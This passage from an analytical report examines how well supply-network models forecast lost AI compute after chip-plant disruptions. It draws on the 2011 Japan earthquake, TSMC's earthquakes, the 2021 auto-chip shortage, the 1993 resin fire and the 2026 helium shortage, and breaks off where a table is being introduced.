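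Japan's growth slowed from 2.6% in the fiscal year before the earthquake to 2.2% in the year after, which gives a rough check on the estimates. If the earthquake had reduced that year's GDP by 2.3%, growth without it would have been about 4.5%, compared with an average of 0.6% over the previous decade. That is hard to believe, unless rebuilding and other spending made up for much of the loss. The 0.47-point estimate fits the slowdown much better, but this doesn't prove it right, because nobody knows how fast Japan would have grown without the earthquake.

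The check is evidence against the simulation's estimate of lost annual GDP, but it doesn't show that the simulation was wrong about the first weeks. Industrial production across Japan was 13.4% lower in April 2011 than a year earlier, and growth had returned to its earlier rate within a year. A model can be right about a severe but short stoppage and still overestimate the annual loss if it leaves out how an economy makes up for lost production.

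Dividing every simulated loss by five would also be wrong, because some of what supported Japan's GDP in 2011 would do nothing for computing power. Construction work can offset lost car production in the national accounts, but it can't replace AI chips. For forecasting compute, it matters more that two careful teams, using the same supply data on a disaster that had already happened, reached estimates almost five times apart.

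### From explanation to forecast

Researchers made all of these estimates when they already knew the outcomes. Carvalho and colleagues, like Inoue and Todo, fitted their model to data from after the 2011 earthquake, so forecasts from either model can be tested only on a different event.

Carvalho and colleagues applied their model to a future earthquake in Tokai, the eastern section of the Nankai Trough. They predict a loss of 0.48 percentage points of GDP growth if the damage is confined to places with at least a 50% chance of very strong shaking within 30 years, and 2.17 points if it extends to places with at least a 10% chance. Inoue and Todo's forecast of about 11% of GDP is for a larger earthquake along the trough, so differences between the models don't explain the whole gap. Neither forecast can be checked yet because no such earthquake has happened since they were made.

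In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Anton Pichler, Marco Pangallo and colleagues used a model of British industries to forecast that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was a 22.1% fall. The model, described in *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (2022), tracks inventories and uses industry analysts' judgments of which inputs each industry could manage without for a short time.

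This is good evidence that a production network model can forecast a national total in real time, but weaker evidence that it can forecast how losses spread through supply links. The lockdown had already begun, so the modellers could estimate how far each industry would have to close and how much demand would fall before they calculated any spread. The total could also be accurate because errors cancelled out, such as an overestimated direct loss and an underestimated indirect loss. With a chip plant failure, most of the uncertainty would be about the indirect loss.

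A forecast for a single plant would also have to identify which customers lose production, and the 2011 data suggest that this is much harder than predicting an average. Carvalho and colleagues' statistical model includes each firm's size, age and location, and its distance from the disaster area in the supply network. It explains about 1.3% of the variation in individual firms' sales over time, and still about 1.3% when random supply links replace the real ones. The real links reveal a clear average effect across hundreds of thousands of firms but barely improve the prediction for any one firm. A firm's sales ordinarily fluctuate by roughly ten times the average effect of the earthquake.

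Distance in the network is a crude predictor because a firm that bought a few office chairs from the disaster area is at the same distance as one that got its only supply of an essential part there. A forecaster who knew what each customer bought, and whether anyone else could make it, should do better. A proper test would compare the firms that a model predicts will stop with those that did. Inoue and Todo instead compared their simulation with a national production index, which a model can match even if it predicts the wrong firms will stop.

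None of these disaster studies tests a forecast of lost chip production. Bloomberg Economics' forecasts for Taiwan don't provide such a test either, because they concern a blockade or war that hasn't happened.

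## How concentrated and how replaceable each step of the AI hardware chain is

The disaster studies found the largest losses among customers of specialised suppliers, and almost everything in an AI chip is specialised. But the number of suppliers varies by step. One company makes the lithography machines, three make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and many rent out finished chips. The damage from losing a supplier depends on whether anyone else makes the same part, how soon customers could switch to it, and how much the other makers have left to sell, which for most was very little in 2026.

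### Lithography

Chipmakers have no second source for ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but these machines were not the main limit on chip production in 2026. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that the company plans with its tool suppliers well in advance and foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion. An analyst on the call mentioned that ASML had just announced more capacity for 2028. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) instead identify cleanroom space as a limit. Cleanrooms are the dust-free halls that chipmakers must build before they can install any machines.

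A model would make a serious error if it treated lithography machines as an ordinary essential input, like blank wafers or chemicals. It would predict that fabs stop soon after ASML does, although fabs can keep running on the machines they already have.

### Advanced logic

TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to make chips at 5 nanometres and below, according to Epoch AI, which uses a range of 85% to 95% in its calculations. Its main competitors are Samsung and Intel. If TSMC stopped all production, the other producers would have to make 7 to 20 times as much as they do now to replace it.

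Moving a chip to another manufacturer is slow. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that it takes about five years. A customer has to learn the new process, design for it, make test chips, and wait while the manufacturer prepares capacity and increases output. Wei has an interest in making a switch sound difficult, and his figure includes time to prepare capacity that a competitor might already have. A customer can also prepare in advance. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is developing its AI5 and AI6 chips with both Samsung and TSMC. They also report that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data centre supply chain, but this doesn't mean that Samsung could take over a processor that Nvidia designed for TSMC.

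New fabs take almost as long. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. The company is adding three fabs for its 3-nanometre process, which most new AI chips use.

| New 3-nanometre fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
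| Arizona (second fab there) | Second half of 2027 |
| Japan (second fab there) | 2028 |

TSMC introduces each new process in Taiwan, close to its researchers. It began volume production at 2 nanometres there in late 2025, so the plants abroad will be a generation behind when they open. In July 2026, it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. The money will pay for packaging plants and fabs at 2 nanometres and below, but Wei gave no firm schedule. TSMC is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan. The foreign plants would be most valuable if a disaster stopped production across Taiwan, but they would help only if someone outside Taiwan could package their wafers.

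TSMC can add some capacity faster by converting equipment from its 5-nanometre lines. Its 3-nanometre output was between 120,000 and 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 180,000 by the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027, according to Taiwanese press reports cited in Jeong's Korean-language article *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (2026). But demand has grown faster. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, still too little to meet orders. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run these lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of the year and to send some steps of the process to other fabs. If TSMC already does this in normal times, it would have few ways left to make up for a lost plant.

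### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. These figures are from the market research firm Counterpoint, as reported by Park (2026) in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (in Korean). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Most of Samsung's gain came in a single quarter, when its share rose by 12 percentage points.

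That jump shows that the leading supplier can lose market share quickly, but not how fast a customer could replace it in an emergency. Samsung had started commercial shipments of HBM4, the newest generation, in February, after long work to develop it and improve its production. Because the shares measure revenue, a higher price for the new memory would also raise Samsung's share, even if it shipped no more memory.

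Each new generation of memory can change which suppliers a chip designer can use. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race*, expected the market to move from HBM3E to the next generation, HBM4, in the second half of 2026. Nvidia wants HBM4 that transfers about 11 gigabits per second through each connection. In March, Chiam and colleagues judged SK Hynix and Samsung closer to this target than Micron. If Micron's memory is too slow for a given chip, that chip has two possible suppliers instead of three.

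Memory makers could also convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, but HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and HBM4 nearly four times. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The same wafers would meet only a fifth to a quarter of that demand once converted to HBM. Memory makers also have little reason to convert, since ordinary memory has become about as profitable as HBM. Like TSMC, they are short of cleanroom space for new lines.

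The memory and logic steps can depend on the same fabs. Each HBM stack sits on a base die, a chip that connects the memory to the processor. TSMC lists base dies among the products of its 3-nanometre lines, while Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre process. An accident at a TSMC fab could therefore cut the supply of some memory as well as processors. Samsung's memory would be less exposed than its competitors' if they buy their base dies from TSMC.

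### Advanced packaging

TSMC controls nearly all CoWoS capacity, but other companies offer similar packaging. Chiam and colleagues report that ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and the American company Amkor have taken on CoWoS work before. Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200 chips for China when it expected export licenses. Intel has its own packaging technology, EMIB, which Google and Amazon are adopting to some extent for their AI chips.

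These examples show that a second source exists for some designs, but not that it could handle the newest ones at short notice. The H200 is an older chip, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses a more complex version of CoWoS that TSMC itself had trouble with at first. According to Epoch AI, too many packages failed until a design change solved the problem in late 2024.

TSMC can expand packaging much faster than logic production. It doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but according to Epoch AI's figures, which come from industry reports, capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and is projected to reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. Jeong cites reports of a possible 260,000 by the end of 2028.

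Even so, it is hard to tell from month to month whether packaging is the bottleneck. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described packaging as tight but easing, and saw logic wafers as the main constraint. In July, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors' offers of packaging because they would let TSMC sell more wafers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that by September, 3- and 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply. A forecast that relied on the March assessment could have been wrong by July.

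### Installed cloud capacity

Ownership of finished chips is much less concentrated than their production. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 11% of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025, the most of any frontier developer. A developer that lost expected deliveries could therefore, in principle, rent some of the rest from a cloud company. Renting also avoids the years of design work needed to change chipmakers, at least if the cloud company has the same kind of chip.

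Very little AI computing capacity was available to rent in early 2026. Chiam and colleagues asked every smaller AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found everything taken. Rental prices were still rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta keeps building what it considers an aggressive amount of capacity and then finds uses for more.

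New computing capacity requires both chips and data centres. Wei blamed the shortage on a lack of chips rather than power, and said in July that TSMC checks the progress of customers' data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage. If that holds, few chips are sitting unused, and there would be little inventory to keep installations going if production were cut.

### How much of each component AI uses

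A shortage hurts AI developers less if other buyers can give up part of their supply. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers.

The method compares demand with supply. On the demand side, Epoch AI infers how many chips each company sold from its revenue, adds chips that were unfinished or unsold, and works out the components they needed. For logic, the formula is

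wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging),

with more than one die per chip where the design requires it. Suppose a wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of them work and 95% of those survive packaging. One million single-die chips then need about 25,000 wafers.

To calculate supply, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000, which is 4% fewer. If TSMC has 90% of the market, the worldwide total is about 445,000. For memory, Epoch AI uses the suppliers' revenue and market shares, checked against Micron's figure of $35 billion for the whole market in 2025. Because designers use the components before they sell the chips, Epoch AI dates the demand for components several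 weeks before the chip sales. It repeats the calculation thousands of times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

Epoch AI's more detailed methodology gives slightly lower shares for 2025, at about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of advanced logic. The two logic shares correspond to nearly the same number of AI wafers, roughly 400,000, and differ mainly because the detailed methodology estimates a larger world supply. Estimates from investment banks and analysts are mostly close to Epoch AI's. For example, JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. This agreement gives some support to Epoch AI's figures, but the estimates are only partly independent because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from analysts' reports.

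Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory, rather than logic, limited AI chip production in 2025. The changes in the four designers' shares of supply, and the memory makers' statements that they had sold out, are better evidence for this than the shares alone. HBM is made largely for AI chips, so AI companies would use most of it even if suppliers had plenty to spare. The designers' share of CoWoS supply fell from 99% in the first quarter of 2025 to 84% in the last, after TSMC had expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025.

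The 16% of CoWoS capacity that the four designers didn't use in late 2025 is a rough upper limit on spare capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that this remainder may consist of purchases by other designers, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, as well as idle capacity, stocks and errors in the estimate.

The low figure for logic is out of date. In 2025 many AI chips still used older 5-nanometre-family processes, but in 2026 all the main product lines are moving to 3 nanometres. Nvidia's new Rubin, Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3-nanometre processes. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

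These percentages are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, because they cover only 3-nanometre wafers and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. Epoch AI estimates that 3-nanometre wafers made up about 37% of all advanced wafers in 2025. If that proportion stayed the same, 60% of 3-nanometre wafers would be roughly 22% of all advanced wafers, not counting the many AI chips that still use 5-nanometre processes. AI's share of advanced logic has therefore probably risen a lot, although part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of chips.

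Phone makers held most of the advanced wafers in 2025, but by 2027 they and other non-AI customers may have only 14% of the 3-nanometre supply between them. This matters for any forecast that relies on AI chip companies outbidding phone makers for wafers.

### Testing the models' assumptions

A model that gives each firm a single product can represent an accident at one TSMC fab only by closing all of TSMC or by cutting all its output by the same percentage. In the second quarter of 2026, 3-nanometre wafers brought in 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue. Closing the whole company would remove more than three times as much wafer revenue as stopping all 3-nanometre production, so the model would overestimate the loss.

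The same assumption can also make a model underestimate the loss, because it hides which products can replace one another. Samsung makes HBM, ordinary memory and logic chips. If the model merges them, a customer short of HBM can use Samsung's spare capacity for other products instead. A modeller can correct an overestimate by shrinking the initial shock, but correcting this underestimate requires data on products.

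To find the world's semiconductor companies, Köse and colleagues first took every firm in the industry codes that known chip companies most often use. Of these more than 800,000 firms, only 21,245 had a business description that mentioned semiconductors, wafers, lithography, integrated circuits or photomasks. Some chip companies may have had no description, but most firms that share a code with a chipmaker evidently do something else. A model that treats them as possible replacements makes TSMC look easy to replace and underestimates the loss of compute.

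Broad codes cause another error even if the model allows no replacement. Suppose dies, packaging and memory all fall under one code for electronic components. On Epoch AI's cost shares for late 2025, TSMC's dies and packaging make up about 31% of what AI chip designers spend on these three inputs. If TSMC stopped production, designers in the model would lose 31% of a single input and their output would fall by 31%, as if they could build chips from the remaining memory. But a designer that gets all its dies from TSMC would lose its entire output once its stocks ran out.

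The Economic Systemic Risk Index assumes that customers can easily replace a supplier with a small market share. The table applies the index's formula to the HBM makers' shares in the first two quarters of 2026. The last column shows the loss if the other makers have no spare capacity.

| Supplier that stops | Market share, Q1 | HBM lost according to the index, Q1 | Market share, Q2 | HBM lost according to the index, Q2 | HBM lost with no spare capacity, Q2 |
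|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 58% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Samsung | 21% | 6% | 33% | 16% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 6% | 18% | 4% | 18% |

Between the two quarters, the predicted damage from losing Samsung nearly triples, although its competitors were no less able to make HBM. In a sold-out market, the index is about right for SK Hynix and much too low for the other two. If competitors had idle lines and chip designers had already approved their memory, the formula's estimate for SK Hynix could instead be too high.

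The index assumes that competitors have spare capacity to replace lost output, which makes forecasts of losses too low for 3-nanometre wafers and HBM in 2026. Inoue and Todo's rule that no firm can exceed its pre-disaster output fits 2026 conditions much better.

That rule is also flawed, because capacity in this industry changes over time. If an accident permanently removes packaging capacity for 14,000 wafers a month from a total of 70,000, the loss is 20%. If the total would have grown to 100,000 within a year, the loss by then is only 14%, so a model that assumes fixed capacity overstates the percentage loss in later months. But planned plants don't reduce the shortfall in wafers, because TSMC would have built them anyway. The shortfall shrinks only if a company adds capacity in response to the accident or opens planned capacity early.

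Both families of models assume that supply links stay as they were before the shock. For logic chips, this is a good approximation for the first months, and probably for the first year or two, because moving to another chipmaker takes so long. Over longer periods, it leads the models to overestimate the cut in compute. This happens sooner for packaging, because Amkor and Intel already do some of it.

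An outdated network can also make a model underestimate the loss from a disruption. A map of the chain from early 2025 would show Nvidia's AI chips coming from the 5-nanometre family of processes. A model using that map would forecast that the failure of a 3-nanometre fab would hardly affect Nvidia, even though the company was then moving its newest chips to 3-nanometre production.

The amounts that flow along existing links change too. Chen reports that TSMC recently gave Amazon's chip division more 3-nanometre capacity. Wei says that TSMC doesn't favour any customer, but Chiam and colleagues see AI companies getting clear priority over makers of consumer electronics. If they are right, a model that spreads a shortage evenly over all customers overstates the loss to AI. The simple models look fairly realistic on prices, however. TechNode reported an expected rise of 15% for 3-nanometre wafers,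 and Wei said that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much. Such a modest increase when wafers are this scarce suggests that TSMC's decisions about who gets them matter more than price.

In the first months after a plant failure in 2026, the most damaging of these assumptions are probably the use of broad industry codes and the inclusion of spare capacity that doesn't exist. Both make forecasts underestimate the loss of compute. Errors that overestimate the loss grow over time, as customers redesign their chips and suppliers build more capacity.

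### A map of the chip industry from company websites

Even with better product categories and replacement rules, forecasts would still require a map of the links between firms. Köse and colleagues made the most ambitious public attempt at one for semiconductors by having a language model read archived company websites. Of the 21,245 firms they started with, 8,538 had their own website, and just over 1,300 ended up with at least one link to another firm, counting partnerships and ownership as well as supply. The 3,407 supply links connect 999 firms.

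Köse and colleagues tested the language model by comparing its answers with those of people who had read the same pages. When the model reported a business relationship, it was right 88% of the time (its precision), and it found 70% of the pages that described one (its recall). When it also had to identify the type and direction of the relationship, precision was 92% and recall 65%. They had instructed it to report nothing in doubtful cases, which keeps false links rare but makes it miss real ones.

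The recall figure covers only relationships that companies mention on their websites, and most companies don't list their suppliers there. The map has about seven supply links per firm, counting both suppliers and customers, but in countries that collect such data, tax records show averages of 30 to 50 across the whole economy.

The commercial database S&P Capital IQ contains 22% of the website links, 2.3 times what chance would produce. This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many links are missing. If the website links were a random sample of all real links, the database would contain about 22% of all real links too. Its 3,031 links would then imply a total of about 13,500, and the two sources together would cover only a third of that total. The true total could be higher, because well-known relationships are more likely to appear in both sources, or lower, because some links in either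 source may be wrong or out of date.

For AI chips, the map's missing quantities are a worse problem than its missing links, which are easier to fill in because the main suppliers are few and well known. TSMC was absent from the web archive for technical reasons, but Köse and colleagues could add it by collecting its press releases and news pages themselves. Without quantities, a company that gets all its processors from TSMC looks the same on the map as one that ordered a few test wafers. The map also often can't separate a large company's divisions. Samsung, for example, uses a single web address for much of its worldwide business, which includes memory, logic chips and phones.

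Epoch AI's estimates supply some of the missing quantities, but they stop at the end of 2025 and divide components by designer rather than by plant. A forecast for a single plant depends on knowing which companies' chips TSMC packages there, and neither source shows this.

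## What past interruptions of chip production did to supply

Accidents at chip plants have usually done less damage than people first feared. The main exception came in 2021, when stoppages at a few plants making cheap, older chips worsened a shortage that was already halting car production around the world. These cases allow a rough comparison between the losses a network model with fixed supply links would have predicted and customers' actual losses.

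### Two earthquakes at TSMC

The earthquake that struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024 was the island's strongest in 25 years. TSMC had over 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). The power stayed on, and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines were undamaged. A weaker earthquake on 21 January 2025 and several aftershocks cost the company more, although it resumed normal production within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025).

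The table compares the losses in TSMC's annual report with the revenue in its quarterly results, published by TSMC (2024) and TSMC (2025).

| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Time until normal production | 3 days | a few days |
| Loss after insurance | NT$3 billion (about $92 million) | NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) |
| Revenue for the quarter | $20.8 billion | $25.5 billion |
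| Loss as a share of revenue | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Much of the damage was to unfinished wafers, which TSMC had to scrap. After the January earthquake, SemiMedia (2025) reported that production had stopped at several plants, including a key site for 3-nanometre chips, and that up to 20,000 wafers could be affected. If all had been 3-nanometre wafers selling for $20,000 each, they would have been worth $400 million, two and a half times the loss TSMC recorded. TSMC probably scrapped fewer wafers or cheaper ones, although its recorded loss also leaves out whatever insurers paid.

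Three weeks after that earthquake, TSMC (2025) warned that revenue for the quarter would be near the bottom of its forecast of $25.0 to $25.8 billion. Revenue came in slightly above the middle of that range, which its finance chief attributed on the *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) to the recovery of much of the lost production. Since TSMC had made the forecast before the earthquake, this is good evidence that the lasting loss was small. The 2024 result is weaker evidence. Revenue beat TSMC's (2024) forecast of $19.6 to $20.4 billion, but the company had made that forecast two weeks after that year's earthquake and could already allow for the damage.

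There is little sign that past interruptions affected the supply of AI chips. In 2024 TechInsights' *Taiwan Earthquake* warned that graphics processors rented from cloud companies might run short. Nvidia consulted its manufacturers and expected no effect on its supply, according to Gulf Business' *Nvidia says it expects no impact to chip supply from Taiwan earthquake* (2024). Fierce Sensors reported that TSMC didn't have to evacuate the site that made Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips, though inspections briefly stopped some equipment. In early 2025, packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips, so a small loss of logic dies may not have reduced AI chip output.

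If no equipment ran for the first ten hours of the 2024 stoppage and 30% stayed idle until the end of the third day, TSMC would have lost about 29 hours of production, or 1.3% of a quarter's output, plus the scrapped wafers. Inoue and Todo's model gives each firm about nine days of stock, so it would correctly predict that customers kept working. But it would not predict the recovery of lost production, because firms in the model can't exceed their pre-disaster output. The Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI) would be of no use here because it can't represent a three-day stoppage.

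TSMC's preparations also limited the damage. The company began to protect its plants against earthquakes after a disastrous one in 1999 (Rogelberg, 2024, *TSMC shrugs off Taiwan's biggest earthquake in 25 years*). A model that estimated damage from the strength of the shaking alone would have ranked the two earthquakes wrongly, because the weaker one cost TSMC more. TSMC may find it harder to make up lost production after the next earthquake, because its 3-nanometre lines were already running at or above their rated capacity in 2026.

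### Texas and Japan in 2021

In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid, and Austin's city-owned utility told Samsung, NXP and Infineon to shut down their local chip plants. Samsung's plant stopped on 16 February and did not fully recover until the end of March. Samsung said the stoppage affected 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won (roughly $270 to $360 million). NXP, a large maker of chips for cars, lost about a month of wafer production and expected to lose about $100 million in sales.

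On 19 March a fire broke out at a Renesas plant in Naka, Japan. Renesas had about 30% of the world market for car microcontrollers, the small processors that run parts such as brakes and engines. The fire burned only about 600 square metres, but Renesas needed a month to restart the production line and until 24 June to restore its full capacity. The company estimated that each month without production would cost it about 17 billion yen ($160 million) in sales.

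Carmakers lost far more. Ford had already lost 17% of its planned first-quarter production to the chip shortage. In April it said it expected to lose about half in the second quarter, partly because of the fire in Japan. In September the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the world's carmakers would lose production of 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue that year because of the shortage.

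Most of that loss had other causes. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and chipmakers had sold the capacity to producers of phones and computers instead. Later in 2021, pandemic closures in Malaysia also interrupted chip packaging. Nobody has a reliable count of how many cars went unbuilt because of the stoppages in Texas and Japan, so forecasters can't use these cases to estimate a ratio of indirect to direct losses.

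These interruptions support the assumption of fixed proportions, because a carmaker can't leave out a brake controller, however little it costs. The index's rule for replacing suppliers fits less well. Renesas, with 30% of the market, would have a replaceability factor of 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43, so a carmaker that bought a microcontroller only from Renesas would lose 43% of its supply of that microcontroller if Renesas stopped all production. The rule assumes that competitors could replace the other 57% at once, but in 2021 they had little spare capacity, and a different microcontroller would have needed new software and tests.

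Chip stocks also mattered a great deal. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota asked its suppliers to keep two to six months' worth of chips. It kept its factories running through the spring of 2021 while many competitors cut production, but in August it too announced a cut, of 40% for September. A model that gives every carmaker the same nine days of stock would have missed this difference between Toyota and its competitors, even with complete data on who buys from whom.

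Carmakers could easily have paid more for chips that cost a few dollars each, but that could not have restored the burned production line, and wafers started elsewhere would have taken months to become finished chips.

### The 1993 resin fire

In July 1993, an explosion and fire stopped a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made about 60% of the world's supply of a high-grade epoxy resin that chipmakers used to seal chips in plastic. Within weeks, the spot price of memory chips (the price for immediate delivery) roughly doubled.

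If chipmakers had needed the resin in fixed proportions and found no other source, world output of plastic-sealed chips would have fallen by about 60% once stocks ran out. The index would give the same figure, because it assigns a replaceability factor of 1 to any supplier with more than half of the market.

The collapse did not happen. Chipmakers used their stocks, other chemical companies increased production, and Sumitomo helped competitors make the resin. World chip sales rose by 29% that year, although higher memory prices account for some of the increase.

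Sumitomo's market share was twice that of Renesas, yet Sumitomo's customers found other supplies much more easily, probably because its product was less specialized. Several chemical companies could make a suitable resin, and a chip worked the same way whichever company's resin sealed it.

### Helium, gas and the Strait of Hormuz

The largest recent test of the chip industry's material supplies began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June but declared the strait closed again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) notes that ship-tracking data showed no Qatari gas tankers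 passing through in August, although some may have switched off their transponders. By late September, Qatari gas traffic had reached its highest level in more than two months, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Boosts LNG Traffic Via Hormuz as Global Shortage Bites* (2026).

The closure could have affected fabs in Taiwan and South Korea in two ways. One was through helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and as an inert gas. Taiwan was especially exposed. Nearly 88% of its imports of rare gases, which include helium, came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

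The other was through electricity. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) normally passes through the strait, and Taiwan and South Korea generate 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas. TSMC alone uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity. In the war's third week, the bank Barclays warned that the conflict could disrupt chip production, and Taiwan reportedly had only 11 days of LNG in stock, according to Zuhair in *Middle East Conflict Could Trigger a 'Black Swan' For Chips*. Zuhair added that even a small cut in TSMC's output could delay AI data centres.

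Epoch AI argued in April that chip production would probably continue even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. One reason it gave was that TSMC's profits are large relative to its electricity bill. Electricity took less than 3% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and operating profit now exceeds half of revenue. At those proportions, a company with $100 of revenue would spend about $3 on electricity and make $50 in profit. A tenfold rise in the price of electricity would add $27 to its costs and leave $23 of profit. By comparison, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%.

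The argument about helium is similar. By one estimate, the chip industry accounts for 24% of world demand, so the two thirds of supply from outside the Gulf would cover its needs almost three times over if chipmakers could outbid other users. Epoch AI was less confident about this part and acknowledged that getting the helium to fabs might be difficult.

Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to cut off other businesses before chip plants if power ran short. During the Texas storm, Austin's utility did the opposite and shut down chip plants that were among the most valuable factories in the city. This exposes a weakness in Epoch AI's argument about electricity, because officials may decide who gets power in a severe shortage, whatever each customer would pay. Taiwan has much stronger reasons than Austin to protect its fabs, but their profits alone would not guarantee them power.

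### Chip output during the helium shortage

Chip production continued through the shortage. On 16 April, TSMC said it bought helium from several suppliers in different regions, had safety stocks and expected no near-term effect on its operations. By then, the Taiwanese government had secured enough LNG to last at least through May. In mid-May, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reported no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production after ten weeks.

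Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was still worried in June, when he called helium an overlooked bottleneck (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). In July, China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, sees this as a sign that China did not expect the shortage to end soon.

TSMC's revenue rose throughout this period.

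| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC's revenue | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | +6% |
| Second | $40.2 billion | +12% |
| Third | $46.7 billion | +16% |

Zhang's *台积电法说会* (2026, in Chinese) reports that TSMC's third-quarter revenue was above the top of its forecast, and that the company raised its expected growth for the whole year to about 44%, from slightly above 40% in July. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026), strong demand for AI also brought a record quarterly profit.

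Revenue is an imperfect measure of production, because TSMC also raised some wafer prices and sold more of its expensive 2-nanometre wafers. But revenue grew by 30% between the first and third quarters, so even if every price had risen by 15%, revenue at constant prices would have grown by about 13%. TSMC's capacity utilisation also rose slightly from the first quarter to the second, whereas a shortage of helium or power would have lowered it.

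The helium shortage continued, with about 30% of the world's supply still cut off in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). A chemistry professor interviewed there had not heard of any company closing a plant, but the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) reported that the shortage was affecting a range of industries, which suggests that users other than chipmakers absorbed much of it.

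### Why fabs kept working

Existing stocks can't be the whole explanation. South Korea said in the spring that its helium reserves would last through June, but the shortage continued for months after that. Buyers in Asia changed suppliers, and by July Taiwan, Japan and South Korea were getting more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

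Fabs can also reuse helium. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses. A plant that recovers 80% must buy the other 20%, so raising the recovery rate to 90% would halve its purchases. The amount of helium a fab must buy per wafer is therefore not fixed, even though the manufacturing process needs the gas.

The disruption raised costs only modestly. Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, Nippon Sanso, planned to raise its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). GlobalFoundries, which makes older kinds of chips, expected the disruption to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026.

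A model with fixed links would have been badly wrong about Taiwan. The next table assumes that stocks have run out, that fabs need helium in fixed proportions and can't recycle more of it, and that Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports also applies to helium.

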